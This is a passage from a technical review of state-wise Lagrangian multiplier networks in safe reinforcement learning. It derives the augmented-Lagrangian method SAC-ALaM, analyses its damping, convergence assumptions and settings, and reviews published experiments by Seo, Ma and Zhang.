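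The speed never reaches 1, because the weight on the cost, λ/(1 + λ), stays below one while the reward in the second state keeps its full weight. Dual ascent would therefore raise the multiplier forever, as if the first state were infeasible. If the reward in the second state were twice as strong, the speed would not fall below 1.5 however large the multiplier became. Dividing by 1 + λ separately in each state thus implicitly caps the penalty.

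Dividing the policy's gradient by one number for the whole batch, such as 1 plus the average multiplier, preserves the balance between states but lets a few infeasible states slow down learning everywhere. If 1% of the states in a batch have a multiplier of 200 and the rest have 0, the average is 2, and the policy's gradient in every state shrinks to a third. Capping the multiplier limits this slowdown, so normalisation works better with a cap than without one.

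## Derivation of a regression target and a quadratic penalty

Caps and bounded outputs limit how large a multiplier can grow, but the penalty still lags behind constraint violations. To address this delay, the augmented Lagrangian multiplier network of Zhang and colleagues adds a quadratic penalty to the policy's loss and trains the multiplier network towards a calculated target. The quadratic penalty responds to a violation at the next policy update.

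### The feasibility function

Zhang and colleagues write the constraint as F(s) ≤ 0 at every starting state. F is a feasibility function, which is zero or negative exactly when the policy stays inside the safe region at every future step. Their algorithm uses the cost value as F, with a cost of 1 in each unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. F can also be a function that measures the worst future violation.

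In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues relax this to F ≤ d, usually with d = 0.1, to keep the policy from becoming too cautious. The formulas below therefore use the violation g = F − d. When d = 0, g equals F and is never negative, so dual ascent can raise a multiplier but never lower it, even after an overshoot.

### Eliminating the slack variable

A quadratic penalty on g itself would also punish slack. The usual way around this is to turn the inequality into an equality with a slack variable p(s) ≥ 0, so that the constraint becomes g(s) + p(s) = 0. With a penalty strength ρ, the augmented Lagrangian is

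−J + E[λ(g + p) + (ρ/2)(g + p)²],

where λ, g and p all depend on the state. The variable p at one state appears in no other state's term, so each p has its own small minimisation problem. Setting the slope in p to zero gives λ + ρ(g + p) = 0, or p = −λ/ρ − g. If that number is negative, the best permitted value is zero. Hence

p = max{−λ/ρ − g, 0} and g + p = max{g, −λ/ρ}.

Substituting this back removes p and leaves the policy's loss:

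−J + E[λ max{g, −λ/ρ} + (ρ/2) max{g, −λ/ρ}²].

Completing the square turns the part inside the average into

(max{0, λ + ρg}² − λ²)/(2ρ).

*One-Shot Optimization with Additional Inequality Constraints* (2026) derives the same expression in the same way for a general problem. The survey *The Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (2025) also derives the classic function for inequalities by minimising over the slack. Earlier, Dai, Ji and colleagues used a quadratic term with a single multiplier in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

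The slope of this expression in g is max{0, λ + ρg}, which is the weight the policy's update puts on the cost at that state. The table shows this weight for λ = 1 and ρ = 3.

| Violation g | Weight on cost without the penalty | Weight on cost with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| −1/3 or lower | 1 | 0 |

The weight rises as soon as the policy breaks the constraint and falls as soon as there is slack, even while the multiplier stays the same.

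### The dual target

At the solution of the constrained problem, the pull of the reward on the policy exactly balances the pull of the cost, weighted by the correct multiplier. A policy that minimises the augmented loss satisfies the same balance with the weight max{0, λ + ρg}. That weight is therefore the multiplier for which the new policy is already optimal under the ordinary Lagrangian, and the method adopts it as the next multiplier:

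λ_target(s) = max{λ(s) + ρg(s), 0}.

So ρ has two jobs. It sets the strength of the penalty in the policy's loss and the size of the multiplier's step.

The regression loss for the multiplier network is then

E[(λ(s) − λ_target(s))²].

### Damping in the speed-limit problem

In the speed-limit problem, the correct multiplier is 1, u is the violation and m is the error in the multiplier. Near the limit, the penalty adds ρu to the policy's slope:

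u′ = −η_x((1 + ρ)u + m) and m′ = η_λ u.

The characteristic equation becomes

s² + η_x(1 + ρ)s + η_x η_λ = 0.

The penalty multiplies the friction by 1 + ρ and leaves the stiffness unchanged, so the system oscillates only when η_λ exceeds η_x(1 + ρ)²/4. With ρ = 3 this threshold is 4η_x, compared with η_x/4 without the penalty, so the multiplier's learning rate can be 16 times as high before the system oscillates.

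The next table repeats the earlier runs, which start at x = 2 and λ = 0 with η_x = 0.01. The figures are approximate.

| η_λ | ρ | Updates until the violation is below 0.1 | Highest λ | Lowest x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 210 | 1.30 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 280 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 86 | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.04 | 3 | 64 | 1.14 | 0.97 |

At the lower rate, the penalty removes the overshoot but the last part of the violation takes longer to disappear. The multiplier still has to collect a total violation of 1/η_λ to climb from 0 to 1, whatever the value of ρ, and the penalty only spreads that total over more updates. The gain comes from the faster multiplier that the extra friction permits. The fastest rate without oscillation goes from 0.0025 to 0.04, and the total violation falls from 400 to 25. (The last row still dips slightly below the limit once, because the starting violation is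 large.)

If the robot's reward increases linearly with its speed, the friction is η_xρ, so any positive ρ damps the oscillations. If the reward is ½x², the friction is η_x(ρ − 1), so ρ must exceed 1 to damp them. Platt and Barr found that penalty strengths from 0.02 to 2 damped the oscillations in their decoding problem, and that 0.2 was enough for both a 5 × 5 and a 20 × 20 grid. They also point out that the penalty does not move the solution, because its gradient is zero wherever the constraint holds exactly.

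The weight λ + ρg has the form of a proportional-integral (PI) controller, where λ adds up past violations and ρg responds to the present one. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* takes its title from this correspondence, and adds that applying PI control on top of an augmented Lagrangian only compounds the penalty and does not produce a new method.

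The penalty quickly compensates for a multiplier that is too low, but it does little to offset one that is too high. With Zhang and colleagues' threshold of 0.1 and their limit of 5 on ρ, slack can lower the weight at a safe state by at most 0.5, so a safe state whose multiplier has wrongly risen to 30 keeps a weight of at least 29.5.

### Damping through a slow critic

Zhang and colleagues describe the penalty as instantaneous feedback. It is only as prompt as the cost critic, which supplies the estimate of g. If a critic's estimate follows the true violation at rate η_c, as in the earlier calculation, the characteristic equation is

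s³ + (η_x + η_c)s² + η_x η_c(1 + ρ)s + η_x η_c η_λ = 0,

and the swings die out only if η_λ < (1 + ρ)(η_x + η_c). The penalty therefore still helps. With ρ = 3, the multiplier can learn four times as fast before the swings start to grow.

But the penalty can now cause oscillation by itself. Suppose the multiplier never moves. The violation and the critic's estimate then obey

s² + (η_x + η_c)s + η_x η_c(1 + ρ) = 0,

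which has complex roots for any positive ρ if the policy and the critic learn equally fast. The policy keeps braking on an outdated estimate, slows down too much, and then speeds up again on another outdated estimate. These swings fade, but avoiding them altogether with ρ = 3 requires a critic about 14 times as fast as the policy.

### The rule for raising ρ

After each multiplier update, the algorithm computes

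v = √E[max{g, −λ/ρ}²],

the root mean square of the residual g + p. This is zero when every state satisfies the constraint and complementary slackness holds. If v exceeds 1/ρ, the rule is

ρ ← min{σρ, ρ_max},

with σ = 1.01 and ρ_max = 5. Otherwise ρ stays the same, and it never falls. Zhang and colleagues justify the rule by rearranging the dual update into g = (λ_new − λ)/ρ, so that for a given change in the multiplier a larger ρ goes with a smaller violation.

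Raising ρ from 1 to 5 takes 162 increases. The algorithm updates the multiplier every 200 gradient steps, so this takes at least 32,400 steps. In a batch of 256, a single state with a violation above 16 pushes v above 1, which is enough to raise ρ from 1. The threshold 1/ρ shrinks as ρ grows, so near the cap a violation of about 3.2 at one state is enough. If infeasible states with violations this large keep appearing in the batches, ρ will end at its cap.

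Zhang and colleagues also argue that a finite cap on ρ is safe because the augmented objective recovers the constrained solution once ρ passes some threshold, but this is true only if the multipliers are correct. In the speed-limit problem, with λ stuck at 0 and ρ = 5, the best speed is 1 + 1/(1 + ρ), about 17% over the limit. With λ = 1, it is exactly at the limit for every ρ. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* states more broadly that a quadratic penalty alone generally misses the constrained solution at every finite strength.

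No single cap suits all problems either. One of the chapter's examples minimises −5x₁² + x₂² subject to x₁ = 1. For any strength below 10, the penalised objective has no minimum, so a policy trained on it would diverge. A cap of 5 would be too low there, and nobody knows the corresponding number for a neural network policy.

### The algorithm step by step

The full algorithm, SAC-ALaM, builds on soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that also rewards the policy for varying its actions. Each cycle starts by collecting experience and training the critics as usual, then continues as follows.

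1. To estimate F at each state in a random batch, the program draws five actions from the policy, takes the higher of the two cost estimates for each action, and averages the five.
2. It takes one gradient step on the policy's augmented loss, with the reward critics standing in for J, and then adjusts the strength of the bonus for varied actions.
3. After every 200 gradient steps, it takes five gradient steps on the multiplier network's regression loss, computes v, and raises ρ if v exceeds 1/ρ.

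λ(s) stays fixed for 200 policy steps between multiplier updates, so during those steps the quadratic term is the only part of the penalty that changes with the policy's behaviour.

### Regression compared with gradient ascent

The calculations for shared weights showed that regression is ordinary gradient ascent when the target is positive and recomputed at every step. Any difference must therefore come from holding the target fixed over several steps or from the target's floor at zero.

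The two-state example can separate these effects. State A is infeasible with a violation of 2, its neighbour B is safe with a slack of 1, and both appear equally often in the batches. With ρ = 1 and a regression learning rate of β = 0.5, five steps give the following multipliers.

| Method | λ(A), λ(B) from a start of 5, 5 | λ(A), λ(B) from a start of 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 8.0, 6.5 | 3.0, 1.5 |
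| Regression, target recomputed at each step | 8.0, 6.5 | 3.5, 2.1 |
| Regression, target fixed for five steps | 6.1, 4.9 | 1.4, 0.6 |
| The initial target itself | 7, 4 | 2, 0 |

When the multipliers start at 5, regression with a recomputed target is identical to gradient ascent. It overshoots the first target at A and raises the penalty on the safe state from 5 to 6.5. Holding the target fixed moves both multipliers in the right direction.

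A fixed target works because the updates stop once the network reaches it. Shared weights move the average level of the two multipliers nine times as fast as the difference between them. After n steps, the regression has closed a fraction 1 − (1 − 2βκ)^n of each quantity's initial gap to its target, where κ is 0.9 for the average level and 0.1 for the difference. Five steps close almost all of the gap in the average level and 41% of the gap in the difference. Under gradient ascent, the average level would keep rising because the violation at A never ends.

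The floor does not help the safe state here. When both multipliers start at 0, the target for B is also 0, so B's slack does not pull λ(B) down in the first step. A's violation then raises λ(B) by 0.8, compared with 0.3 under gradient ascent. The floor does help against forgetting, because a safe state whose multiplier has reached zero no longer pushes the shared weights down. But with a slack of at most 0.1 and ρ at most 5, the target reaches zero only at states whose multiplier is already 0.5 or less.

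It is unclear whether the published algorithm holds the target fixed. Its pseudocode takes five steps on the loss and includes no stored copy of the network or the targets. Read literally, it performs five steps of gradient ascent wherever the target is positive. Zhang and colleagues found that regression trained more steadily than gradient ascent, which may be due to a fixed target in their code, the effect of the floor, or differences in step size.

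Zhang and colleagues train the multiplier network at a learning rate of 0.00001, so holding the target fixed for five steps would make even less difference. If their optimizer, like Adam, moves each weight by about the learning rate, and the 256 units in the last hidden layer each output about 1, the multiplier changes by about 0.0026 per step and 0.013 over five steps. At a violation of 2 with ρ = 5, the target is 10 above the output, so the network covers roughly a thousandth of the distance before the next target replaces this one. To benefit from a fixed target, a designer would have to store it and take many more steps, or larger ones.

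### The convergence theorem

The theory behind the method assumes that the network reaches its target exactly. Under that assumption, the updates have a useful property. The dual function d(λ) is the lowest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach for a given multiplier function, and the correct multipliers maximise it. Each update picks the multiplier function that maximises

d(λ) − (1/2ρ)‖λ − λ_k‖²,

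where λ_k is the current one. This is a proximal point step. It responds to the violation that remains after the policy has adapted to the new multiplier, whereas plain dual ascent responds to the violation under the old one.

In the speed-limit problem, the policy's best response to a multiplier error m leaves a violation of −m/(1 + ρ). The proximal update shrinks the error to m/(1 + ρ), so it converges for every positive ρ. With ρ = 3, a multiplier that starts at 0 moves to 0.75, 0.94 and 0.98. Plain dual ascent with an equally well-trained policy multiplies the error by 1 − η_λ at each update and diverges if η_λ exceeds 2.

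Zhang and colleagues use this structure to prove two theorems. They first show that the policy that minimises the augmented loss at λ_k also minimises the ordinary Lagrangian at λ_{k+1}. It follows that the distance to any optimal multiplier function λ* never increases:

‖λ_{k+1} − λ*‖² ≤ ‖λ_k − λ*‖² − ‖λ_k − λ_{k+1}‖².

Adding these inequalities shows that the squared steps have a finite sum, so the steps shrink to zero and the multipliers converge weakly to an optimal function. By the second theorem, any weak limit point of the policies satisfies the constraint and earns the highest reward among policies that satisfy it.

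Weak convergence means that the multiplier's average over any fixed region of states converges. It doesn't guarantee convergence at individual states, which is what someone reading the multiplier map would want.

Rockafellar (1976), in *Monotone Operators and the Proximal Point Algorithm*, proved weak convergence for a general class of problems that includes this one, even with errors in each update, provided the errors have a finite sum. He gave a counterexample in which the errors shrink to zero but the sequence never converges. A network that covers a thousandth of the distance to each target is far from meeting the finite-sum condition.

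### Assumptions of the theorem

The proof needs several conditions that deep reinforcement learning does not meet. The multiplier network must represent every target exactly, and the policy must fully minimise its loss before each update. The reward and the cost value must be bounded and vary continuously with the policy.

The total reward must also be concave in the policy and the cost value convex at every state. The braking car violates this condition. Consider a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 35 metres from the obstacle. If it doesn't brake, its cost value is 0.83. If it brakes at a constant 6 metres per second squared, it stops in time and its cost value is 0. Convexity would require a cost value of at most 0.42 at 3 metres per second squared, halfway between these rates. But at that rate the car still crashes, around the 21st step, and its cost value is 0.81. Such problems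 are usually made convex by describing a policy by how often it visits each state and action, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to extend to state-wise constraints.

The proof also assumes that an optimal multiplier function exists. This matters because, by Rockafellar's theorem, the sequence stays bounded if and only if a solution exists. If a state is infeasible, there is no solution, because raising that state's multiplier always raises the dual function. Zhang and colleagues say that multipliers from a network on a bounded state space are naturally bounded. This is true of each network separately, but not of the whole sequence, because the multipliers can grow from one update to the next.

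For convex problems, the consequences of infeasibility are fairly mild. Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor (2025), in *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms*, proved that the violation approaches its smallest attainable value even though the multipliers diverge. Under mild conditions, the solutions approach those of the "closest feasible problem", which optimises the original objective among the points with the least total squared violation. A policy would then reduce danger as far as possible at infeasible states and earn reward where it can. The multipliers would grow quickly. For example, at an infeasible state with a violation of 2, each exact update at ρ = 5 adds 10 to the multiplier.

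When the threshold is zero, an optimal multiplier may not exist even if every state is feasible. Suppose the robot's cost is (x − 1)² above a speed of 1 and zero below it, and the threshold is zero. For a multiplier λ, the best speed is 1 + 1/(1 + 2λ), which is always above the limit of 1, so no finite multiplier is correct. With ρ = 3 and exact updates, λ reaches about 13 after 1,000 updates and 130 after a million, while the speed slowly approaches the limit. A threshold of 0.1 gives a finite correct multiplier of about 1.08. The relaxation in Zhang and colleagues' experiments therefore also closes a gap between their theory and their choice of F.

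### Costs of the penalty and the target

The method adds settings to an algorithm that already has many: the starting value of ρ (which Zhang and colleagues' table of settings omits), ρ's growth factor and cap, and the number of regression steps per update.

The penalty also makes the policy's loss stiffer, so that it curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. In the speed-limit problem its curvature is 1 + ρa², where a is the slope of the constraint. If the designer multiplies the cost by ten, a is 10, and with ρ = 5 the curvature is 501. A policy learning rate of 0.01, which worked before, now multiplies the error by −4 at each step, and any rate above 0.004 diverges. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* describes the same effect for any number of variables. The curvature grows with the penalty in the directions that change the constraint and stays the same in the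 others, so one learning rate has to work for both.

Capping ρ limits the stiffness but not the weight on the cost. A violation can reach almost 100, so at ρ = 5 the penalty can add about 500 to the weight on a state's cost in a single policy update. A cap on λ would not prevent this, because the extra weight does not pass through the multiplier network.

An error in the cost critic also enters both the policy's loss and the dual target. In the earlier example, where the critic's error creates a false violation of 0.05 at a safe state, a penalty with ρ = 5 immediately adds 0.25 to the weight on the cost and adds another 0.25 to the target at every multiplier update. A network that fitted its targets would pass Ma and colleagues' infeasibility threshold of 2 after about eight updates. Taking the higher of two cost estimates makes this kind of error more likely.

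## Settings reported by the authors of working algorithms

Training a multiplier network requires choosing learning rates, update intervals, an output function and perhaps a cap on the multiplier. The published settings were enough for training to succeed on at least a few tasks. They vary widely, and some reverse the order of speeds that the convergence theorems require.

The table below compares six algorithms. Feasible Actor-Critic, SAC-ALaM and the reachability method were discussed earlier. The reachability method has two versions, one built on soft actor-critic (SAC) and the other on PPO, a standard algorithm that learns only from newly collected data. Seo's algorithm and the highway-driving algorithm of Fischer and colleagues also build on PPO. The sixth algorithm, from *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (2021), adjusts the safety constraint while it trains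 the policy. Arrows show how a rate changes over a run, a "step" is one gradient step on the critics, and a dash means there is no value to compare.

| Source | Policy learning rate | Multiplier learning rate | Multiplier updates | Output layer | Cap on λ | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 0.00003 → 0.000001 | 0.00005 → 0.000005 | Every 6 or 12 steps (policy: every 2 or 4) | Linear | None listed | Training starts late |
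| *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, PPO version | 0.0003 → 0 | 0.0001 → 0 | – | Softplus | λ_max, in the proof | – |
| *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, SAC version | – | 3% → 10% of the policy's | – | – | λ_max, in the proof | – |
| *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* | – | – | – | – | λ_max, in the proof | – |
| Fischer and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | – |
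| Seo | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | Once per round of new data | Softplus | None listed | Initial bias of 20 or 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | Five steps after every 200 | – | None on λ, 5 on ρ | – |

The paper on the highway algorithm gives no learning rate, update interval, output function or cap for the multiplier, so the algorithm cannot be reproduced from the paper alone. Zhang and colleagues report detailed settings but omit the output function of the multiplier network.

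### Speed relative to the policy

A learning rate alone does not determine how fast a network moves, because the networks also differ in how often they update. A fairer measure is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates per step. The relative speed of the multiplier is then

(multiplier rate × multiplier updates per step) / (policy rate × policy updates per step).

In the speed-limit tasks of Ma and colleagues, the multiplier's learning rate, divided by the number of steps between its updates, starts at 0.00005/6. The same figure for the policy starts at 0.00003/2, so the ratio of multiplier to policy is 0.56. The two figures end at 0.000005/6 and 0.000001/2, a ratio of 1.7. The ratios are the same in the obstacle tasks, where both networks update half as often.

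| Source | Relative speed at the start | Relative speed at the end | Update intervals included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seo, PPO Lagrangian Network | 1 | 1 | No |
| Ma and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.7 | Yes |
| *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, PPO version | 0.33 | 0.33 | No |
| *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, SAC version | 0.03 | 0.1 | No |
| Seo, re-run of Feasible Actor-Critic | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
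| Zhang and colleagues | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | Yes |

The theorems require a ratio that shrinks to zero, and none of these does. The ratio for Feasible Actor-Critic triples, because Ma and colleagues cut the policy's learning rate by a factor of 30 and the multiplier's by only 10. If both rates fall linearly over the whole run, the multiplier's rate exceeds the policy's after about 95% of training. Both networks change slowly by then, so the reversal probably does less harm than one would expect from the final ratio. The starting ratio of 0.56 matters more, because it means the two networks learn at similar speeds for most of the run.

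Seo's ratio of 1 overstates how fast his multiplier moves. His pseudocode takes one multiplier step per round of data, while the policy maximises its objective on the same data, which normally takes many steps. With 50 policy steps per round, for example, the effective ratio would be 0.02. So his advice to use a learning rate similar to the policy's doesn't mean that the two networks should move equally fast.

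These learning-rate ratios apply to the networks' weights, but the optimizers also rescale the gradients. Ma and colleagues use Adam, and Zhang and colleagues use RAD, an optimizer designed for reinforcement learning. Under Adam, a gradient that always has the same sign moves a weight by about the learning rate at every update, or about 10,000 times the learning rate over 10,000 updates. If the sign flips at random, most of the steps cancel and the weight moves only about 100 times the learning rate. An infeasible state that recurs in the batches pushes the multiplier steadily upwards, while a policy near its optimum receives mostly noisy gradients. The multiplier can then drift much faster than the policy even at a ratio below 1.

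By the same reasoning, a ratio of 1/400 is not necessarily too slow. In the earlier estimate, a multiplier that adds up 256 hidden units rises from 0 to 2 in about 780 updates, or about 31,000 gradient steps, with the settings of Zhang and colleagues. That is less than 1% of a run of four million steps if the program takes one gradient step per step of experience. With the initial settings of Ma and colleagues for obstacle tasks, the same rise takes about 1,900 steps.

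Ma and colleagues trained Feasible Actor-Critic with four parallel learners on an asynchronous system, in which a learner can compute a gradient from weights that are already a few updates old. A single-machine implementation with the same settings would have different delays.

### Late starts and high starts

Ma and colleagues appear to have delayed training the multiplier network until the cost value was close to the threshold, though their description is loosely worded. They give no figure for "close" and do not say whether the test applies to each state or to a batch average. Their pseudocode does not include the rule.

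The late start may have helped because of the threshold and the linear output layer. In the obstacle tasks the threshold is 10, and a newly initialised critic typically outputs values near 0, so almost every state appears to be about 10 below the threshold. Gradient ascent would respond by pushing the multiplier network's outputs below zero. A negative multiplier in the policy's loss would reward danger. Even if the program replaced negative values with zero, undoing 1,000 early updates would take about 1,000 updates with the constraint violated, or 12,000 training steps at one update every 12 steps. Starting late avoids this and gives the critic time to learn.

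A softplus output would keep the multiplier positive but would not remove the delay. Waiting for the cost value also means relying on an estimate that may be wrong. If the critic learns slowly, the multiplier can stay off while the policy is already violating the constraint.

Seo instead started the multiplier high in his Goal tasks, with an initial bias of 20. This suits a strict limit, such as the cost limit of zero he set in the Car Goal task, where a robot car drives to a target among hazards. Costs are never negative, so there is never any slack under this limit, and delaying the penalty would not protect the network.

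Seo allowed a cost of 0.3 per step in his Car Button task, where the car has to press buttons among more obstacles. With this limit, a bias of 20 made learning unstable, so he returned to 0. The looser limit creates slack at every harmless step, so a high initial multiplier starts far above its correct value in most states and has to come down. This explanation fits both tasks, but Seo did not test it. He also found in preliminary runs that large starting values destabilised Feasible Actor-Critic.

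### Cut-offs for an infinite multiplier

To judge feasibility from the multiplier network's output, a designer has to choose a cut-off above which a multiplier counts as infinite. Ma and colleagues divided the average length of the reward gradient by that of the cost gradient, since the correct multiplier balances the two. The result was 2, which they used as the cut-off in their obstacle tasks.

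This calculation estimates a typical finite multiplier, not the largest one. Suppose three feasible states sit exactly at the threshold, with cost gradients of length 1 and reward gradients of length 0.5, 1 and 4.5. Their correct multipliers are 0.5, 1 and 4.5, and the ratio of the averages is 2. A cut-off of 2 would label the third state infeasible even though a safe policy exists there. Ma and colleagues call the cut-off heuristic and leave a more careful design to future work.

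The cut-off of 2 also does not carry over to other algorithms. Seo's network has an initial bias of 20, so practically every state would count as infeasible before training began. Seo uses no cut-off and reads the output as a graded warning that rises as the robot approaches an obstacle. He suggests that a safety filter could override the policy when the warning is high, which would need a threshold. Fischer and colleagues don't give the value of their cut-off or explain how they chose it.

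Ma and colleagues argue against replacing the multiplier with the cost value, because a violation alone doesn't distinguish a state that no policy could make safe from one that a better policy could. They also note that cost estimates are inexact. In the episodes they examined, some states had moderate multipliers, as expected at the edge of safety, but estimated cost values that were not exactly at the threshold.

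The first objection is sound if the policy has had time to improve. The second is weaker because the multiplier network learns from the same critic. The network adds up many of the critic's estimates, so random errors partly cancel, but a lasting error in the critic carries over to the multiplier.

### Changes to the constraint

Some designers also changed the constraint that the multiplier responds to. Fischer and colleagues use a safety index, a number that is positive in dangerous situations and grows as another vehicle gets closer or approaches faster. The cost at each step is positive if the index is positive and doesn't fall fast enough, or if it changes from safe to positive. The cost is negative when the index is lower than required, but never below −0.1. They added this floor because the policy could otherwise keep lowering its cost by staying further and further from other cars,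 which would make it too conservative.

Because of the floor, violations can be much larger than slack. If the index contains the squared distance, closing the gap from 10 to 9 metres in one step raises the index by 19, assuming the closing speed stays the same. If the state is already dangerous, the cost is at least 19, and offsetting it would take 190 steps at the greatest possible slack, ignoring discounting. Fischer and colleagues don't report the exponent they used, so the actual imbalance may be smaller or larger.

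*Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* uses a similar index but lets training adjust its three parameters: a safety margin, an exponent on the distance, and a weight on the approach speed. A badly chosen index can make states infeasible because no action lowers it fast enough, and their multipliers then grow until they reach λ_max. At feasible states, complementary slackness makes the multiplier times the violation zero. What remains of the objective is

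λ_max × (the average violation, counting only infeasible states) + a constant.

The algorithm changes the index to lower this quantity. The cap is essential because the objective would be infinite without it. Its exact value matters less because it multiplies the whole term and does not change which index is best.

In a simple collision-avoidance task, a search over sampled actions found that nearly all the states the robot visited were feasible under the adjusted index. Adjusting the index therefore removes a cause of unbounded multiplier growth instead of limiting its effects. However, the index parameters need an even lower learning rate than the multiplier, and each state's influence on them is weighted by that state's multiplier. An erratic multiplier network would therefore distort the constraint as well as the policy.

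Seo limits the cost of each step instead of the cost value, so his multiplier can learn from measured costs without waiting for a critic. But the multiplier then no longer responds before a violation happens. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 15 metres from an obstacle, is certain to crash, yet its cost at that moment is zero. Only the collision raises the multiplier, and the penalty can reach the earlier state only through the network's shared weights.

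### Gaps in the evidence

Ma and colleagues report that their algorithm oscillates and is sensitive to how the multiplier network is updated. Seo's re-run suggests that slowing the multiplier does not stop the oscillation. He used a multiplier learning rate of 0.00000005, a thousandth of Ma and colleagues' initial value, and a policy learning rate 100 times larger than the multiplier's. These rates are much closer to the order the theorems require, yet the cost still fluctuated strongly. His run also used graded costs instead of zeros and ones, a fixed bonus for varied actions and a different critic learning rate, so the fluctuation can't be traced to any one setting.

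Comparisons between algorithms have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues use the slowest multiplier in the table, but they also changed the policy's loss, the training of the multiplier network, the threshold and the number of cost critics. The settings alone cannot show whether the slow multiplier was necessary, helpful or merely harmless.

Papers seldom report settings that failed. Ma et al. and Zhang et al. give only the learning rates they chose, so readers cannot tell whether other values would have worked. Seo, however, reports failed learning rates as well as the unstable starting values. On a Goal task, multiplier learning rates of 0.003 and 0.03 ended with returns near zero, while 0.0003 did not. Seo used different biases for different tasks, and Ma et al. used different update intervals, which suggests that some settings had to fit the task.

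The reports are not independent either. Ma and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues worked at Tsinghua University, and research centres there funded the reachability and joint-synthesis projects. Their similar settings may therefore come more from shared code and habits than from separate groups reaching the same result.

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also reports a test of one setting, the learning rate of the network that estimates whether a state can be kept safe. When this rate is cut to a hundredth of its usual value, the multiplier "quickly explodes", the policy becomes very conservative, and the reward falls to practically zero. A multiplier can thus grow out of control because another network learns too slowly, even if the multiplier's own learning rate stays the same.

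## Controlled experiments on multiplier networks

Few researchers have isolated the effect of a single setting on multiplier networks by changing it and keeping the others fixed. Their experiments cover only the learning rate, the starting value and the regression target. Most other evidence comes from comparisons of whole algorithms, which differ in several ways at once.

### Learning rate

Seo trained his PPO-based algorithm with multiplier learning rates of 0.0003, 0.003 and 0.03, which are 1, 10 and 100 times the policy's rate. In his task, Point Goal, a simple simulated robot travels to a target among hazards. Each run lasted 1,000 epochs of 30,000 steps, and the initial bias was 0.

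Every run except the one at 0.0003 had a return near zero. At 0.03 the multiplier rose quickly and swung widely, and at 0.003 it climbed steadily to about 500.

With a multiplier of 500, the cost penalty overwhelms the reward in this task. The robot's reward equals the distance it moves toward the target, and a typical cost inside a hazard is 0.1 per step. One such step therefore cancels the reward for 50 units of progress, although a hazard is only 0.4 units wide. A policy that hardly moves then scores better than one that risks briefly entering a hazard.

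The cost limit may explain why the multiplier never came back down. Seo does not state the limit for Point Goal, but it was zero for the car version of the task. If the same limit applied here, the updates could only raise the multiplier, and the sweep compared three speeds of growth. The run at 0.0003 may have looked stable only because it ended before the multiplier became large. A much longer run at that rate, or a sweep with a looser limit, would test this.

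*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* also tests how sensitive Feasible Actor-Critic and a single-multiplier algorithm are to the multiplier's learning rate. Swings in the multiplier disturbed the learning curves, and higher rates could reduce performance sharply. Both problems were worse in Feasible Actor-Critic. The paper recommends setting the multiplier's learning rate far below the policy's.

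The same research group had already chosen a slow multiplier for its software package, *SafeRL-Kit*, which updates the multiplier every 12 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 and the policy every 2 steps at a rate of 0.0003. By the measure used earlier for published settings, the multiplier network moves at about 1/180 of the policy's speed. Ma and colleagues started their own runs of Feasible Actor-Critic at a relative speed of 0.56, about 100 times that of *SafeRL-Kit*.

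### Starting value

Seo swept the initial bias, also on Point Goal, with a learning rate of 0.0003. A bias of 20 worked better than 0, 40 or 60, and the cost fell steadily in all four runs.

The runs with biases of 0 and 20 ended with similar multipliers, yet the cost fell less in the run that started at 0. Seo suggests that the policy had already settled into behavior that later penalties could not easily change. PPO policies usually become less random as they train, so a late penalty has fewer alternative actions to reinforce, which would fit his explanation. Another possibility is that the two networks assigned very different penalties to individual states, which the multiplier curves could not show because they plot only one average per epoch.

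A bias of 20 also gives every state a penalty of about 20 from the start. Seo did not test a fixed penalty of 20 or a single multiplier that starts at 20, so we cannot tell from his sweep how much of the improvement came from the state-dependent part of the network. He also does not say how many seeds (runs that differ only in their random numbers) each curve represents.

### Regression against gradient ascent

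Zhang and colleagues tested the regression towards a dual target in their algorithm, SAC-ALaM, by replacing it with ordinary gradient ascent. They ran both versions with five seeds and plotted average curves with 95% confidence intervals, but gave no numerical results. The gradient-ascent version oscillated more, earned less reward and was less safe.

This is the only direct test of the regression target, but the paper omits details needed to interpret it. If the program recomputes the target at every step, regression differs from gradient ascent mainly in step size. The paper does not give the learning rate or the number of steps for the gradient-ascent version. If the two versions learned at different speeds, the test partly compared learning rates, to which multiplier networks are sensitive. Sweeping the learning rate for both versions would separate its effect from that of the regression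 target.

The experiment also tests only part of SAC-ALaM, which makes two changes to Feasible Actor-Critic (the paper's SAC-LagNet baseline).

| Training of the multiplier network | Ordinary policy loss | Policy loss with quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | SAC-LagNet | Gradient-ascent version of SAC-ALaM |
| Regression to the dual target | No run | SAC-ALaM |

Comparing the two algorithms in the top row would isolate the effect of the quadratic penalty, but the paper plots them in separate figures and does not compare them. Results for the remaining cell would show whether regression helps without the penalty.

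Curves averaged across runs also understate oscillation. If five runs swing by the same amount but out of step, their average typically swings a little under half as much as a single run. None of these papers measures the swings directly, for instance by the standard deviation of the cost over time within each run, so their claims about oscillation are based on how the curves look.

### Stabilisers without a separate test

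Several of the most common remedies have no controlled test on a multiplier network in any of these papers.

| Change | Runs that vary only this change |
|---|---|
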